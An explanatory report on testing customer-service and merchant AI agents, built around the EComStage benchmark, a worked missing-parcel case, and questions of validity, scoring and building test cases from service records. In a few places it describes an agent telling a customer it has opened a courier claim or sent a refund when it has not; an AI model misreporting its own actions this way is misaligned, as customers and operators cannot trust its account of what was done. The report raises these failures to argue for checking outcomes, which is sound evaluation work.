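# Benchmarking AI agents on customer-service and merchant work: perception, planning and action tasks and what they predict

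## What service and merchant agents do, and three ways to test them

A customer-service agent is a language model that talks with a company's customers and looks up information and changes records in the company's systems. Online shops use such agents to answer questions about products, track orders and pay refunds. Large marketplaces also use them with sellers and advertisers, who write in about rejected advertisements, slow promotions or a balance they want back. Work that serves the shopper is called customer-oriented, and work that concerns or serves the seller or advertiser is called merchant-oriented.

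Companies test agents before release because agents can make mistakes, such as paying a refund wrongly. They usually use a benchmark, which is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring the results. Many benchmarks give one score for the finished job. *EComStage* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead scores three stages separately: perception (understanding the request), planning (choosing the procedure) and action (giving the answer or carrying out the step). Operators want either kind of score to predict how an agent will do with real customers. How well it predicts this depends on details that are easiest to see in a single case.

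### A parcel that the record shows as delivered

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her parcel never came and asks for a refund. The order record lists it as delivered yesterday. The courier may have left it at the wrong house, a neighbour may have it, or the courier may have scanned it early and will deliver it tomorrow. The agent cannot tell which from the message, and if it guesses badly, the shop loses money or a customer.

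The agent must follow the shop's policy, meaning its written rules and procedures, rather than guess. Amazon's *Find a Missing Package that Shows as Delivered* describes the customer's side of one such policy. The customer confirms the address, looks for a delivery photo or a notice of an attempted delivery, checks the place named in her delivery instructions, asks her household and neighbours, and waits 48 hours, because couriers sometimes scan parcels before they arrive. She can also ask the carrier. If the parcel is still missing and the order came from a third-party seller, an independent business trading on Amazon's site, she contacts that seller. If Amazon shipped the order, she contacts Amazon's customer service within 30 days of the expected delivery.

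On its parcel-tracking site, Amazon instead tells customers to wait 36 hours and then contact the seller. Forty hours after the scan, a customer has waited long enough under this rule but not the other, so an agent has to know which one covers the order.

To find out, it uses tools, which are functions in the company's software that the model can call. One returns the record for an order number, another fetches the delivery photo, and another pays a refund on a given order. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks tool use into separate decisions: whether to call a tool, which one, which inputs it needs, and what values to give them. The values are easy to overlook, but a refund call that contains the number of the customer's other order may run without error and refund the wrong parcel.

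Suppose the shop ships its own orders, applies the 48-hour rule and refunds any parcel that is still missing afterwards. A competent agent might then proceed like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the message: a parcel is missing, the customer wants a refund, and she has given no order number | Perception |
| 2 | Looks up her recent orders | Action |
| 3 | Works out which order she means, and sees that its record contradicts her | Perception |
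| 4 | Chooses the procedure for parcels that show as delivered, over the ones for late parcels and for returns | Planning |
| 5 | Opens the delivery photo; asks her about the address and the neighbours | Action |
| 6 | Takes in the results: the address is right, the neighbours have nothing, the photo is too dark to settle the matter | Perception |
| 7 | Works out that the 48 hours have not passed, so no refund is due yet | Planning |
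| 8 | Explains the wait, opens a claim with the courier and sets a date to return to the case | Action |

The agent goes through the stages more than once. A lookup counts as an action even when the agent does it only to understand the request. Step 7 is the correct decision under this shop's policy, although it is the step most likely to displease the customer, who asked for a refund and does not get one.

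The agent changes nothing in the shop's systems until step 8, when it adds a claim and a date. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome of a task, which is the state of the records at the end, from what the agent wrote in the conversation. This matters because an agent can tell the customer it has opened a claim when no claim exists. She couldn't tell from the conversation, and would find out only when the date passed and nothing had happened.

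In some versions of the case, the agent should hand off the conversation to a human worker. The policy may reserve the decision for staff if, for example, the photo clearly shows somebody else's front door or the customer accuses the courier of theft. But a handoff is a failure if the agent makes it at step 4 because it could not find the procedure. A low handoff rate is therefore good only if the agent still hands off the cases that belong with staff.

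The model also depends on the harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. If the harness leaves out today's date, even an excellent model cannot work out whether 48 hours have passed. Anthropic therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together. If a shop buys a model because of its published score but runs it in a different harness, it is, strictly speaking, using a different agent from the one tested.

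A merchant case has the same stages but a different difficulty. An advertiser writes that the platform has rejected her advertisement, and asks why. The agent has to work out whether she wants the reason, a faster review or her money back, since one angry message can contain all of these (perception). It picks the workflow for rejected content over similar ones, such as the workflow for promotions that drew too few viewers (planning). Then it looks up the reviewer's decision, explains which rule the advertisement broke and what she could change, and sends the advertisement back for review if the policy allows (action). The platform already holds the facts, so the agent doesn't need to ask anyone else for them. The explanation is the hard part, because it has to be specific enough for her to fix the advertisement without disclosing internal details of the platform's systems. Zhao and colleagues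 include this restriction in their own instructions for answering customers and merchants.

### Where the three stages come from

Robot builders used almost the same division decades before language models. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the dominant view of the early 1980s, known as sense-plan-act. A sensing system turned raw sensor data into a model of the world, a planner used that model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan, with information flowing only in that direction. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that a builder needed a working version of every piece before the robot could run at all, and that changing one piece could force changes in its neighbours. He instead built up complete behaviours in layers, starting with a robot that only avoided objects. Gat adds two problems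 with the one-way scheme. The world may change during planning, and if a step has an unexpected result, the later steps run in the wrong circumstances. A service agent can fail in both ways. For example, a customer might find her missing parcel while the agent is preparing a refund, or the refund tool might return an error and the agent might send the confirmation anyway.

The second precedent is closer to customer service. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews telephone systems that companies deployed mostly in call centres. One module converted speech into an abstract statement of what the caller meant, a decision rule chose the system's next move, and another module put that move into words. (The paper calls the decision rule a "policy", but in this report "policy" always means the company's rules.) A mistake in the first module passed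 to the rest. *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect by planting errors in the understanding module of a system that booked cinema tickets. As the error rate rose from zero to 20%, the success rate of a hand-written decision rule fell from 41% to 12%, while that of a rule learned by trial and error fell only from 91% to 76%. Systems with learned rules could also learn to double-check details with the user. Getting a detail wrong, such as the film, did more harm than misreading the type of request. In the parcel example, this would mean that picking the wrong order is worse than mistaking a complaint for a question. In a present-day agent, one language model usually does all of this work, so the stages a tester defines often don't match separate parts of the software.

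### Three ways to test an agent

**A static test** freezes the case at a chosen point. The tester gives the model the list of procedures, along with the conversation and order record as they stood before step 4, asks which procedure applies, and compares the reply with a reference answer. Nothing the model does changes what comes next, so every model gets the same input, and a team can repeat the test after each change to its software.

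Most of the expense comes from writing good cases. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. A task can easily miss that standard. If the parcel case left out the hour of the scan or who shipped the order, two experienced service workers could reasonably disagree about the refund.

In a static test, the agent's earlier choices don't affect the situation it faces. If the tester freezes the case before step 7, the history already contains a sensible question about the neighbours and the customer's reply, so a model that would never have asked still gets the information. If the tester freezes it before step 4, the right order has already been found, which corrects any mistake the model would have made at step 3. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly judge that static tests in general are cheaper and simpler to run but usually give a less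 accurate picture of how the system performs.

**A simulated test** has the agent converse with a simulated customer, as in τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline service. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer from a written brief. The brief identifies her order and states that the address is right, the neighbours don't have the parcel, and she wants a refund and is losing patience. The agent works on mock copies of the company's systems, which change as it acts. The tester fixes the customer's goal and circumstances, the policy and the starting records, but not the wording or the order of events. If the agent doesn't ask about the neighbours, it has to continue without that information. If it issues a refund by mistake, the refund stays in the mock records for the scorer to find.

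Simulated customers are older than language models. Young and colleagues explain that researchers needed them because too few real users were willing to help train a system. In the cinema experiment by Li and colleagues, the simulator already had a goal that the agent could discover only by talking to it.

This kind of test takes more work and computation. Someone has to build the mock systems and write the briefs, each conversation takes many calls to two models, and the tester has to repeat each case because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The tester also has to reset the records between runs, and Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment. Otherwise the agent may open the parcel order and find the refund it paid in the previous run. The simulated customer can also introduce errors. For example, the model playing her might do part of the agent's job by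 mentioning the neighbours before anyone asks.

**A live trial** uses real customers and real records. Its most careful form is the A/B test, in which two versions of the agent serve different customers during the same period. The company controls little beyond the two versions and who gets which. If it assigns customers at random, a courier strike or a holiday rush should affect both groups about equally, so a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the versions perform differently. Anthropic says such a test takes days or weeks, with enough traffic, and shows less about why one version did better. Customers also meet the agent's mistakes before the company can correct them.

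A less obvious drawback of live testing is that the company may never learn the right answer, which is known in a static or simulated test because the designer decided where the parcel was. A customer who receives a refund and then finds the parcel in the shed has little reason to write in again, so her case will look like a success. Anthropic lists the lack of a known right answer among the weaknesses of monitoring a live system. Companies therefore rely on what they can count, such as whether the customer contacts them again about the same order.

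In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues group simulations and live service together because both respond to what the agent does. The difference is large for an operator, because a wrong refund in a simulation costs the shop nothing. Mohammadi and colleagues write that agents commonly move from mock systems to live deployment as they prove trustworthy, but that a simple agent that can't edit records might go straight into live use. By that reasoning, a shop could let an agent read out tracking information to real customers well before letting it pay for missing parcels.

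### What a score is evidence of

Each conclusion people draw from an agent's test score needs its own evidence. For example, if an agent scores 90% on a set of parcel cases, people may conclude that it understands customers or that it will do well in service.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an early statement of it by Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who wrote about tests of qualities that nobody can measure directly. Understanding a customer is such a quality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing tested.

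If every message about a lost parcel in a perception test contains the word "missing" and no other message does, a model could earn full marks by spotting the word, then fail to understand a customer who writes "still nothing here". Another model may understand the message but lose marks because it answers in a full sentence when the scoring program accepts only a category number. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% demanded particular output formats, which can be difficult in themselves. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds the question of content validity, which is whether a test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure. For example, a parcel test that ends when the model chooses a procedure does not cover the conversation with the customer.

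A test has predictive validity if agents that score better on it also do better in live use. To check this, the shop needs to compare the parcel-test scores of several agents, or several versions of one, with how well each settled real complaints about missing parcels. One agent with a high score and a good record is little evidence, since a low scorer might have done just as well. Such comparisons are not routine. In the review by Bean and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2024 and benchmarks of every kind, 53.4% of the articles gave some evidence of construct validity and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

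A test can have one kind of validity and lack the other. A planning test may measure planning accurately but predict little about live performance if most live failures come from couriers who report their scans late. A test may also rank agents correctly without measuring the skill it is named for, because a stronger language model tends to do better at many things. A shop could safely use such a test to choose between two agents, but not to decide which part of the chosen agent to repair.

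## Dividing the work into stages, as EComStage does

EComStage tests perception, planning and action on separate sets of cases. An end-to-end test of the missing-parcel case would instead run the whole conversation and check whether the agent opened the claim, held back the refund and told the customer it had done so.

The same model can score very differently under the two methods. GPT-4o averages 83.17 out of 100 on EComStage. *ECom-Bench*, by Wang, Peng and colleagues, tested it on whole customer-support jobs with a simulated customer, and it reached only 10–20% on pass^3, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all three attempts. This measure is severe: an agent that completes every task half of the time would score 0.5³, or 12.5%. But that doesn't explain the whole gap, because an agent with a pass^3 of 20% can have an average single-attempt success rate of at most 58%,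 the cube root of 0.2. The rest could come from harder tasks or from the difficulty of getting many steps right in a row, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

A whole-job score is closer to what an operator cares about, but it gives little help in finding what to fix. If the agent refunds the parcel 20 hours after the scan, it may have misread the time, applied the procedure for late parcels, or chosen the right procedure and then called the wrong tool. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for testing planning separately because final success also depends on tool calls, unstable software and the agent's ability to recover. If a model plans well but still fails to finish, they suggest looking for the fault in execution. Bean and colleagues also advise benchmark builders to measure the components of a composite ability separately.

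EComStage's results show how an average can hide a weakness. GLM4-9B, a small open model, averaged 73 and picked the right workflow for merchants 80% of the time. But when it had to judge whether a merchant had been rude to a customer, a yes-or-no question, it was right 38% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Like other static tests, stage tests also take little compute. A full run of EComStage takes 4,804 single replies. Zhao and colleagues capped each reply at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a model writes at most about 2.5 million tokens. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a Salesforce test of 555 whole business jobs, each simulated conversation can run to 30 turns (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026). A team could reasonably run such conversations only on versions of its agent that have already passed a stage test.

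### The seven tasks

EComStage draws its cases from real service records, and several of its researchers work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social-media and shopping company. A model's answer on one task never becomes the input to another.

| Task | Stage | Input | Required output | Side | Items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Rewrite | Perception | A conversation | The customer's last message, made clear and complete | Customer | 233 | Text similarity |
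| Attitude Classification | Perception | A chat and the merchant's latest message in it | 1 for a negative attitude, 0 for a friendly one | Merchant | 424 | Accuracy |
| Query Match | Perception | A customer's question and a list of standard questions | The closest standard question | Customer | 1,927 | Accuracy |
| Intent Recognition | Perception | A conversation | One of eight category numbers | Customer | 1,367 | Accuracy |
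| Scenario Route | Planning | A conversation | One of six scenario letters | Merchant | 164 | Accuracy |
| Solution Decision | Action | A chat, the customer's current question and a list of replies | The ID of the best reply | Customer | 487 | Accuracy |
| RAG-QA | Action | A question and reference text | A written reply of up to 200 words | Both | 202 | Text similarity |

In **Query Rewrite**, the model rewrites messages that make sense only in context. If a customer who has been discussing a jacket writes "does it come in blue?", the model must replace "it" with "the jacket". The instructions forbid the model from answering the question, adding or removing important information, or rewriting greetings.

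In **Attitude Classification**, the model classifies the attitude of a merchant's message to a customer. Negative messages include insults, sarcasm, politeness meant as an insult, and replies that dismiss a complaint. **Query Match** resembles help-page search. Annotators supplied a list of standard questions for each case, and the model copies out the one closest to what the customer asked.

In **Intent Recognition**, a model assigns a conversation to one of eight categories: questions before a purchase, placing an order, shipping, returns and refunds, problems with the product received, prices, the store or platform, and casual talk or feedback. The model may choose only one, even when two could apply, as with the missing parcel. The shipping category runs from dispatch to receipt and includes misdelivered parcels, while the refund category covers requests made after receipt or after the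 order is complete. The customer wants a refund on an order that the record lists as delivered but that she never received, so a careful reader could defend either category.

**Scenario Route** uses six situations that an advertiser or seller might write in about:

- a review that rejected the advertisement, or is taking too long
- a check that product details match a linked post
- a promotion that fell short of expected results, with a request for reasons or a refund
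- a promotion that ran too fast or too slowly, brought too few conversions, or left money unspent
- the review of content for a collaboration
- a slow or rejected refund of an account balance

An advertiser's complaint about too few conversions (purchases by viewers, for instance) fits two of these descriptions, because both entries about promotions include missing conversions. The list has no option for a request that fits none of the descriptions.

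In **Solution Decision**, the model chooses the best reply from a prepared set and gives its ID. In **RAG-QA**, it writes the reply itself from documents found by a search, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

For the two written tasks, Zhao and colleagues compare the model's text with a reference by a human annotator. They use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 4,096 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists *a* and *b*, which is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), multiplied by 100. A score of 72 therefore measures how closely the model's replies resemble the references, not the percentage of replies that were correct.

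### How well the names fit the tasks

Perception has 3,951 of the 4,804 items, or 82%. Three of its tasks test whether a model can work out what a customer means. In Attitude Classification, the model instead assesses the merchant. A platform might use such a classifier to find sellers who insult their customers, but the score is weak evidence of whether an agent would understand a merchant who came to it for help.

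The planning stage has only one task, Scenario Route, in which the model answers each of 164 conversations with a single letter. Zhao and colleagues define the stage as formulating an action plan, but the model never writes a plan, puts steps in order or decides that a step has to wait. Its instructions are to "identify the user's intent" and match that to a scenario, which is nearly the same as the instruction for Intent Recognition. In the parcel case, a task like this would cover choosing the procedure for parcels that show as delivered (step 4), but not recognising that 48 hours have not yet passed (step 7).

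Sun and colleagues test planning more fully. In 1,109 of their cases, the model must write a complete plan before acting, naming each tool, its inputs and the reason for using it. In another 900, the model is given a partly finished job and must propose the next one to three steps. A language model judges whether the answer would work. GPT-4o got 19.5% of the complete plans right, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.0%. On Scenario Route, GPT-4o scored 85.98 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.54. The comparison is rough because the cases come from different kinds of work, but a buyer who used Scenario Route to measure planning would have thought the two models about equal.

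GPT-4o made errors in that test that a six-way choice does not measure. It misunderstood the goal in only 1.7% of its complete plans, but it broke a stated constraint in 43.7% and made a logical error, such as leaving out a step that a later one needs, in 36.4%. Scenario Route also does not let a model decline a task that cannot be planned. When Sun and colleagues withheld information that the task required, GPT-4o correctly declined only 39% of the time.

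In EComStage's Action tasks, the model picks or writes a reply. It calls no tool and changes no record. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of spoken assistants, orders evidence in six levels: the signal, its meaning, the interaction, the task, the consequence for outside records, and the outcome for the person. The survey treats a benchmark that checks only a proposed tool call as evidence only that a model can form a call. EComStage doesn't check even a proposed call. In the parcel case, a model could earn full marks by picking the reply "I have opened a claim with the courier" when no claim exists.

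RAG-QA also mixes the stages. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a test of retrieving knowledge and answering from it, but their published prompt already contains the retrieved text. The prompt also requires the model to decide whether the request is clear, judge whether the text is useful, and choose between answering, declining and asking a question before writing a reply. A poor reply could therefore come from a mistake in understanding or planning, even though the task is labeled Action.

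A task's stage in EComStage is also tied to whether it serves customers or merchants. All the Planning items concern merchants, and no Action task is for merchants alone. If a model does badly on Scenario Route, a tester cannot tell whether it plans badly or knows little about the advertising business. Separating the two would require planning cases for customers and action cases for merchants.

### What 33 models scored

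Zhao and colleagues tested 33 models released up to 2025, from tiny open ones to the leading commercial ones of the time. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are a record of that generation. (In the model names, B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query Rewrite | 69.33 | 82.49 | DeepSeek-V3 |
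| Attitude Classification | 38.44 | 88.68 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Query Match | 89.93 | 98.81 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| Intent Recognition | 43.96 | 90.42 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Scenario Route | 53.66 | 89.02 | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B (tied) |
| Solution Decision | 15.61 | 94.25 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
| RAG-QA | 62.23 | 72.13 | Claude Sonnet 4 |

Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, has the best average at 85.61, although it leads none of the seven tasks. The older Qwen2.5-72B follows at 85.00, and Claude Sonnet 4 leads the commercial models with an average of 84.21. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no model excels at every task, at every stage and for both sides. Some of the evidence for this is strong. Claude Sonnet 4 beats Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct by 4.1 points on Intent Recognition but loses to it by 19.5 points on Solution Decision. With that many cases, neither gap is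 plausibly due to chance.

Other differences are too small to trust. When a model answers *n* cases and gets a share *p* of them right, the 95% interval around its score is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GPT-4o scored 85.98% on the 164 Scenario Route cases, so its interval runs from about 81% to 91%, and 15 other models scored within that range. The two models tied for first place got 146 conversations right, one more than Claude Sonnet 4. Zhao and colleagues ran each model once and give no intervals. This is common, as Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

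Query Match, the largest task, has enough cases to measure small differences between models, but 23 of the 33 models score 97 or higher, so there are few differences to measure.

The overall average calls for even more caution because it weights the seven task scores equally, regardless of how many examples each task has. One answer on Scenario Route moves it as much as about 12 answers on Query Match. Four of the seven scores come from Perception and only one from Planning. If each stage counted equally, Qwen2.5-72B would overtake Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct for first place, 84.7 to 84.4, largely because of seven Scenario Route conversations.

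The mean also combines five accuracies with two text similarities as though they were in the same units. RAG-QA scores span 10 points and Solution Decision scores span 79, so Solution Decision has far more influence on the ranking. Averaging only the five accuracies drops Claude Sonnet 4 from fifth place to eighth. An operator would do better to ignore the average and look at the scores for the tasks closest to its own work.

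### Why a small model beat larger ones

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the smallest models in the comparison, had the lowest score on Intent Recognition, 43.96. But on Solution Decision it scored 78.85, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (74.74) and DeepSeek-R1 (66.74), a very large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Zhao and colleagues call the Solution Decision scores unstable and suggest that the task depends on reasoning over several turns of conversation. That would explain low scores in general, but not why a very small model outscored a very large one.

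The lead over Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. It is 20 correct answers out of 487, or about one and a half times the standard error, the gap that chance alone typically produces. Comparing the two models case by case would be a sharper test. The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is 59 answers, more than four standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The explanations that follow are inferences that the paper does not test.

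The model may have lacked information that the annotators used. In the guidelines for multiple-choice tasks, Zhao and colleagues told annotators to follow any "scheduling rules" that specified a preferred solution, and to consult a field of extra information. If no option suited the request, annotators were to choose the most conservative one. The published example prompt for Solution Decision contains the chat, the question and the options, but no scheduling rules or extra information.

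Suppose the options for the missing parcel include "please wait until 48 hours have passed" and "we will refund you today". The right answer depends on the shop's rule. If the rule is to wait, a capable model that hasn't been given it may reasonably choose the refund and be marked wrong, while a weak model may choose correctly by luck or habit. The published prompt is only an example, so the full cases may well include the rules somewhere in the chat history. A tester could check whether missing rules affect the scores by adding them and running the task again.

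The limit of 512 tokens on each reply may have hurt DeepSeek-R1, because a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it names an option, leaving the scorer with no answer. But the same limit applied to every task, and DeepSeek-R1 still beat DeepSeek-V3, a related model that answers more directly, on four of the seven, including Intent Recognition and Scenario Route. So the limit can explain the Solution Decision result only if that task led to longer reasoning than the other multiple-choice tasks did. This is possible, because the model has to judge several full replies against a chat. Counting the unfinished replies for each task would show whether it happened.

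The way the researchers filtered the cases may have favoured Qwen models. They used Qwen3-235B-A22B to discard cases in which the answer did not seem to fit the question, which could leave cases on which Qwen models tend to agree with the reference. Qwen models have seven of the eight best scores on Solution Decision, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the other. But being a Qwen model is not enough to score well, since Qwen3-1.7B scored only 53.39, compared with 73.51 for Qwen3-32B.

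Some of the low scores may come from the required answer format. Llama3.2-3B got 77.44 on Scenario Route but 15.61 on Solution Decision. A model could score that low by writing out its chosen reply when the scorer accepts only the reply's ID. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format on its own and allowing retries, which would show whether a model chose badly or answered in the wrong form. Shuffling the options would show whether a model favours a certain position, such as the first in the list. Without these checks, the ranking on Solution Decision is weak evidence about which model would serve customers better.

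### Testing the stage names against the scores

Another way to test the stage names is to compare models' scores across tasks. If two tasks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on the two should correlate more strongly than scores on tasks that measure different abilities. Researchers who design psychological and social measures call these properties convergent and discriminant validity.

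In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models ranked about as similarly on benchmarks named for different capabilities, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", as on benchmarks named for the same one. A shared answer format was a stronger predictor of how closely two benchmarks agreed than a shared capability name, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 when the two were used together.

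Benchmarks with different names can measure different things, however. Models that did well on benchmarks of refusal (declining harmful requests) tended to do badly on benchmarks of over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Researchers had designed the over-refusal tests to catch a failure that refusal tests miss.

The same check is possible on EComStage's 33 rows of scores. The correlations below are calculated from the published table and do not appear in the paper. A value of 1 means that two tasks' scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relation.

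| Pair of tasks | Stages | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Query Match and Intent Recognition | Both Perception | 0.84 |
| Intent Recognition and Scenario Route | Perception and Planning | 0.71 |
| Intent Recognition and RAG-QA | Perception and Action | 0.66 |
| Solution Decision and RAG-QA | Both Action | 0.42 |
| Query Rewrite and Attitude Classification | Both Perception | 0.16 |

Scores on Query Match and Intent Recognition agree as expected for two tests of one ability, but the other pairs of tasks fit their stage names poorly. Scores on the two Action tasks agree less with each other than scores on RAG-QA and Intent Recognition do. Scores on the only Planning task closely follow those on Intent Recognition, as expected given the similar prompts.

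These figures are rough, and one extreme result can shift them considerably. Removing GLM4-9B, which scored 38.44 on Attitude Classification, raises the lowest correlation in the table from 0.16 to about 0.43. Many of the models also belong to the same few families. Desai and colleagues warn that general ability may lift a model's scores on everything, making different skills look alike, so a high correlation between two tasks is limited evidence that they measure the same skill. Scenario Route might still measure a distinct skill that is hard to detect among these 33 models because they differ so much in size. Showing this would require models, or versions of one model, that understand requests equally well but route them differently.

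### Other ways to divide the work

An operator can divide service work along other lines, and the choice affects what a low score is useful for.

Some benchmarks divide the work by type of business task. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) sorts 19 tasks from customer service, sales and price quoting into four skills: querying databases, reasoning over text, executing workflows and complying with policy. This separates executing a workflow from complying with policy, which EComStage's Planning stage does not do. For example, an agent may know the steps for handling a missing parcel but still propose a refund that the rules forbid.

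*OxyEcomBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese retailer JD.com, divides about 6,300 cases by the person the work serves. It adds the platform operator, who checks listings and advertisements, to customers and merchants. EComStage's Attitude Classification would arguably fit better in that third group. Across 20 models, the average score was 67.5 on merchant tasks, 64.3 on platform tasks and 55.4 on customer tasks. No model that could read both text and images led in all six of the benchmark's subject areas.

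The customer tasks include predicting what a shopper will buy. Models averaged 3.1 out of 100 on the text version of that task, which lowers the customer average, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that customers are harder to serve. Separate scores for customer and merchant tasks can help a company decide where to deploy an agent first, provided the tasks resemble its own.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the business-phone company Dialpad, divides the work between two software components, an orchestrator and a skill executor. The orchestrator reads a request and routes it to a workflow, a tool or a person. The executor carries out a workflow that has already been chosen, collecting missing details, calling tools, following the procedure and handling errors and refusals. EComStage's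 Scenario Route task tests the orchestrator's role, but no EComStage task tests the executor's.

Laskar and colleagues tested 17 models as executors and graded several aspects of each conversation from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3.5-9B scored similarly on correct tool use (2.95 and 3.09), but GPT-5.4-nano scored higher on communication (3.51 against 2.86). A shop choosing between them would learn that the main thing to improve in Qwen3.5-9B is its communication. If the orchestrator and the executor are separate programs, the shop can also use a low score to identify which one to change.

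Results from newer models are a reason to measure routing and execution separately. *MobilePA-Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that operate a phone. In one part of the test, the assistant had to load a suitable procedure, or set of procedures, from 20 written ones before doing anything else. Seven leading models from different developers loaded the right procedures in 97% to 100% of cases, but loaded them and also finished the job in 68.5% to 94.5%. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest completion rate, although it loaded the right procedures 98.5% of the time. Phone tasks are not customer service, but these results suggest that choosing from a short list of procedures may no longer distinguish the best models, while carrying out the procedures still does.

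A tester can also keep the job whole and label it with the capabilities it requires. Banerjee and colleagues use 36 capability tags, which the agent never sees, and 133 of their 555 tasks have more than one. The agent passes or fails each task as a whole, but the testers keep the result of each check so they can look for the cause of a failure. *OmniaBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, has ten capability labels, including planning and tool use, and counts each task towards every label that applies to it. This suits real work, which usually requires several skills at once. But an agent that plans well and then enters a wrong order number would lose credit for both planning and tool use, so a team that relied on the label scores alone could try to fix the wrong thing.

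Marking several stages on the same case avoids this. *PCA-Bench* (2024), which covers driving, household robots and games, divides decisions into perception, cognition (reasoning about the situation) and action. Each case has a reference answer for all three, so a tester can locate the error. For the missing parcel, a tester would write down the correct order and its status, the rule that applies, and the proper next step, then mark the model's answer against each. A model that looked at the wrong order but applied the 48-hour rule to it correctly would lose the mark for perception and keep the one for planning. In EComStage, those marks would come from unrelated conversations. Marking every stage takes more work, because an annotator has to decide on three answers for each case instead of one.

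## Turning service records into test cases

A company can build a benchmark from its customer-service chat logs, call transcripts and order records, but raw records make poor test cases. They contain real names and addresses, they have no reference answers, and the workers who handled the cases may have made mistakes. A benchmark team therefore samples records, selects tasks, removes private data, writes reference answers, filters out faulty cases and checks the rest. Each step loses some features of the live work, seldom at random, so the finished test may be easier or harder than that work and may suit some models better than others.

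Zhao and colleagues built EComStage from real service conversations, which they edited and translated. The Dialpad study also began with real service records, but Laskar and colleagues kept the procedures that human workers followed on calls and used language models to invent new customers who needed those procedures.

### Sampling records and selecting tasks

For the Dialpad study, Laskar and colleagues selected the ten industries with the highest recurring revenue, then the three organisations in each with the most calls, so the roughly 350,000 transcripts came from at most 30 organisations. Big call centres probably follow scripts more closely than small businesses do, so the results may not apply to small businesses.

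Zhao and colleagues chose EComStage's seven tasks as the most frequent and critical ones in the platform's work, but those two criteria can conflict. Questions about sizes arrive all day, while reports of hijacked seller accounts may arrive once a week, yet mishandling one of those reports can do more harm than a hundred wrong answers about sizes. A team that ranks tasks by frequency will leave out hijacked accounts unless somebody deliberately adds them. The EComStage paper doesn't give any task's share of the platform's live work, so readers can't tell how much of that work the seven tasks cover.

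A team may also choose records because they are easy to score. For *CirrusBench*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 test cases from customers' support tickets for cloud computing services. They used only successfully resolved tickets from the 20 most frequent categories. A resolved ticket includes an answer that worked, which makes the reference answer easy to write. But this rule excludes customers who gave up and problems that nobody could solve, and an operator would want to know how an agent handles those cases.

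Copying the live mix has a drawback of its own, because service traffic is repetitive. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, faced this at the company T-Tech, where many internal applications send a language model the same few templates with different details filled in. They compared ways of sampling from about 100,000 monthly requests:

| Sampling method | Variety of the requests | Distance from the live mix of applications |
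|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 |
| Picking the requests that differ most | 0.944 | 0.683 |
| Grouping by template first | 0.953 | 0.281 |

The first measure is the average difference in wording between two sampled requests. The second is how far the mix of requests in the sample differs from the mix in live traffic, with 0 meaning they have the same proportions. A random sample matched the traffic but was full of near-duplicates. Picking the most different requests gave more variety but badly distorted the mix.

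The third method gives each template a number of cases proportional to the square root of its traffic. If one template produced 10,000 requests and another produced 100, a random sample would contain about 100 times as many cases of the first. A square-root sample contains only ten times as many, so the rarer template has enough cases to measure. Because the mix still differs from live traffic, an average over the sample estimates live quality only after reweighting.

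### Removing private data

Removing names, phone numbers and order numbers takes little away from a benchmark, because an agent can look up an invented order number as easily as a real one. Zhao and colleagues went further with EComStage, removing "overly detailed internal operational procedures" and keeping only high-level descriptions where necessary. They also rewrote product rules in general terms and replaced the names of software functions with random ones.

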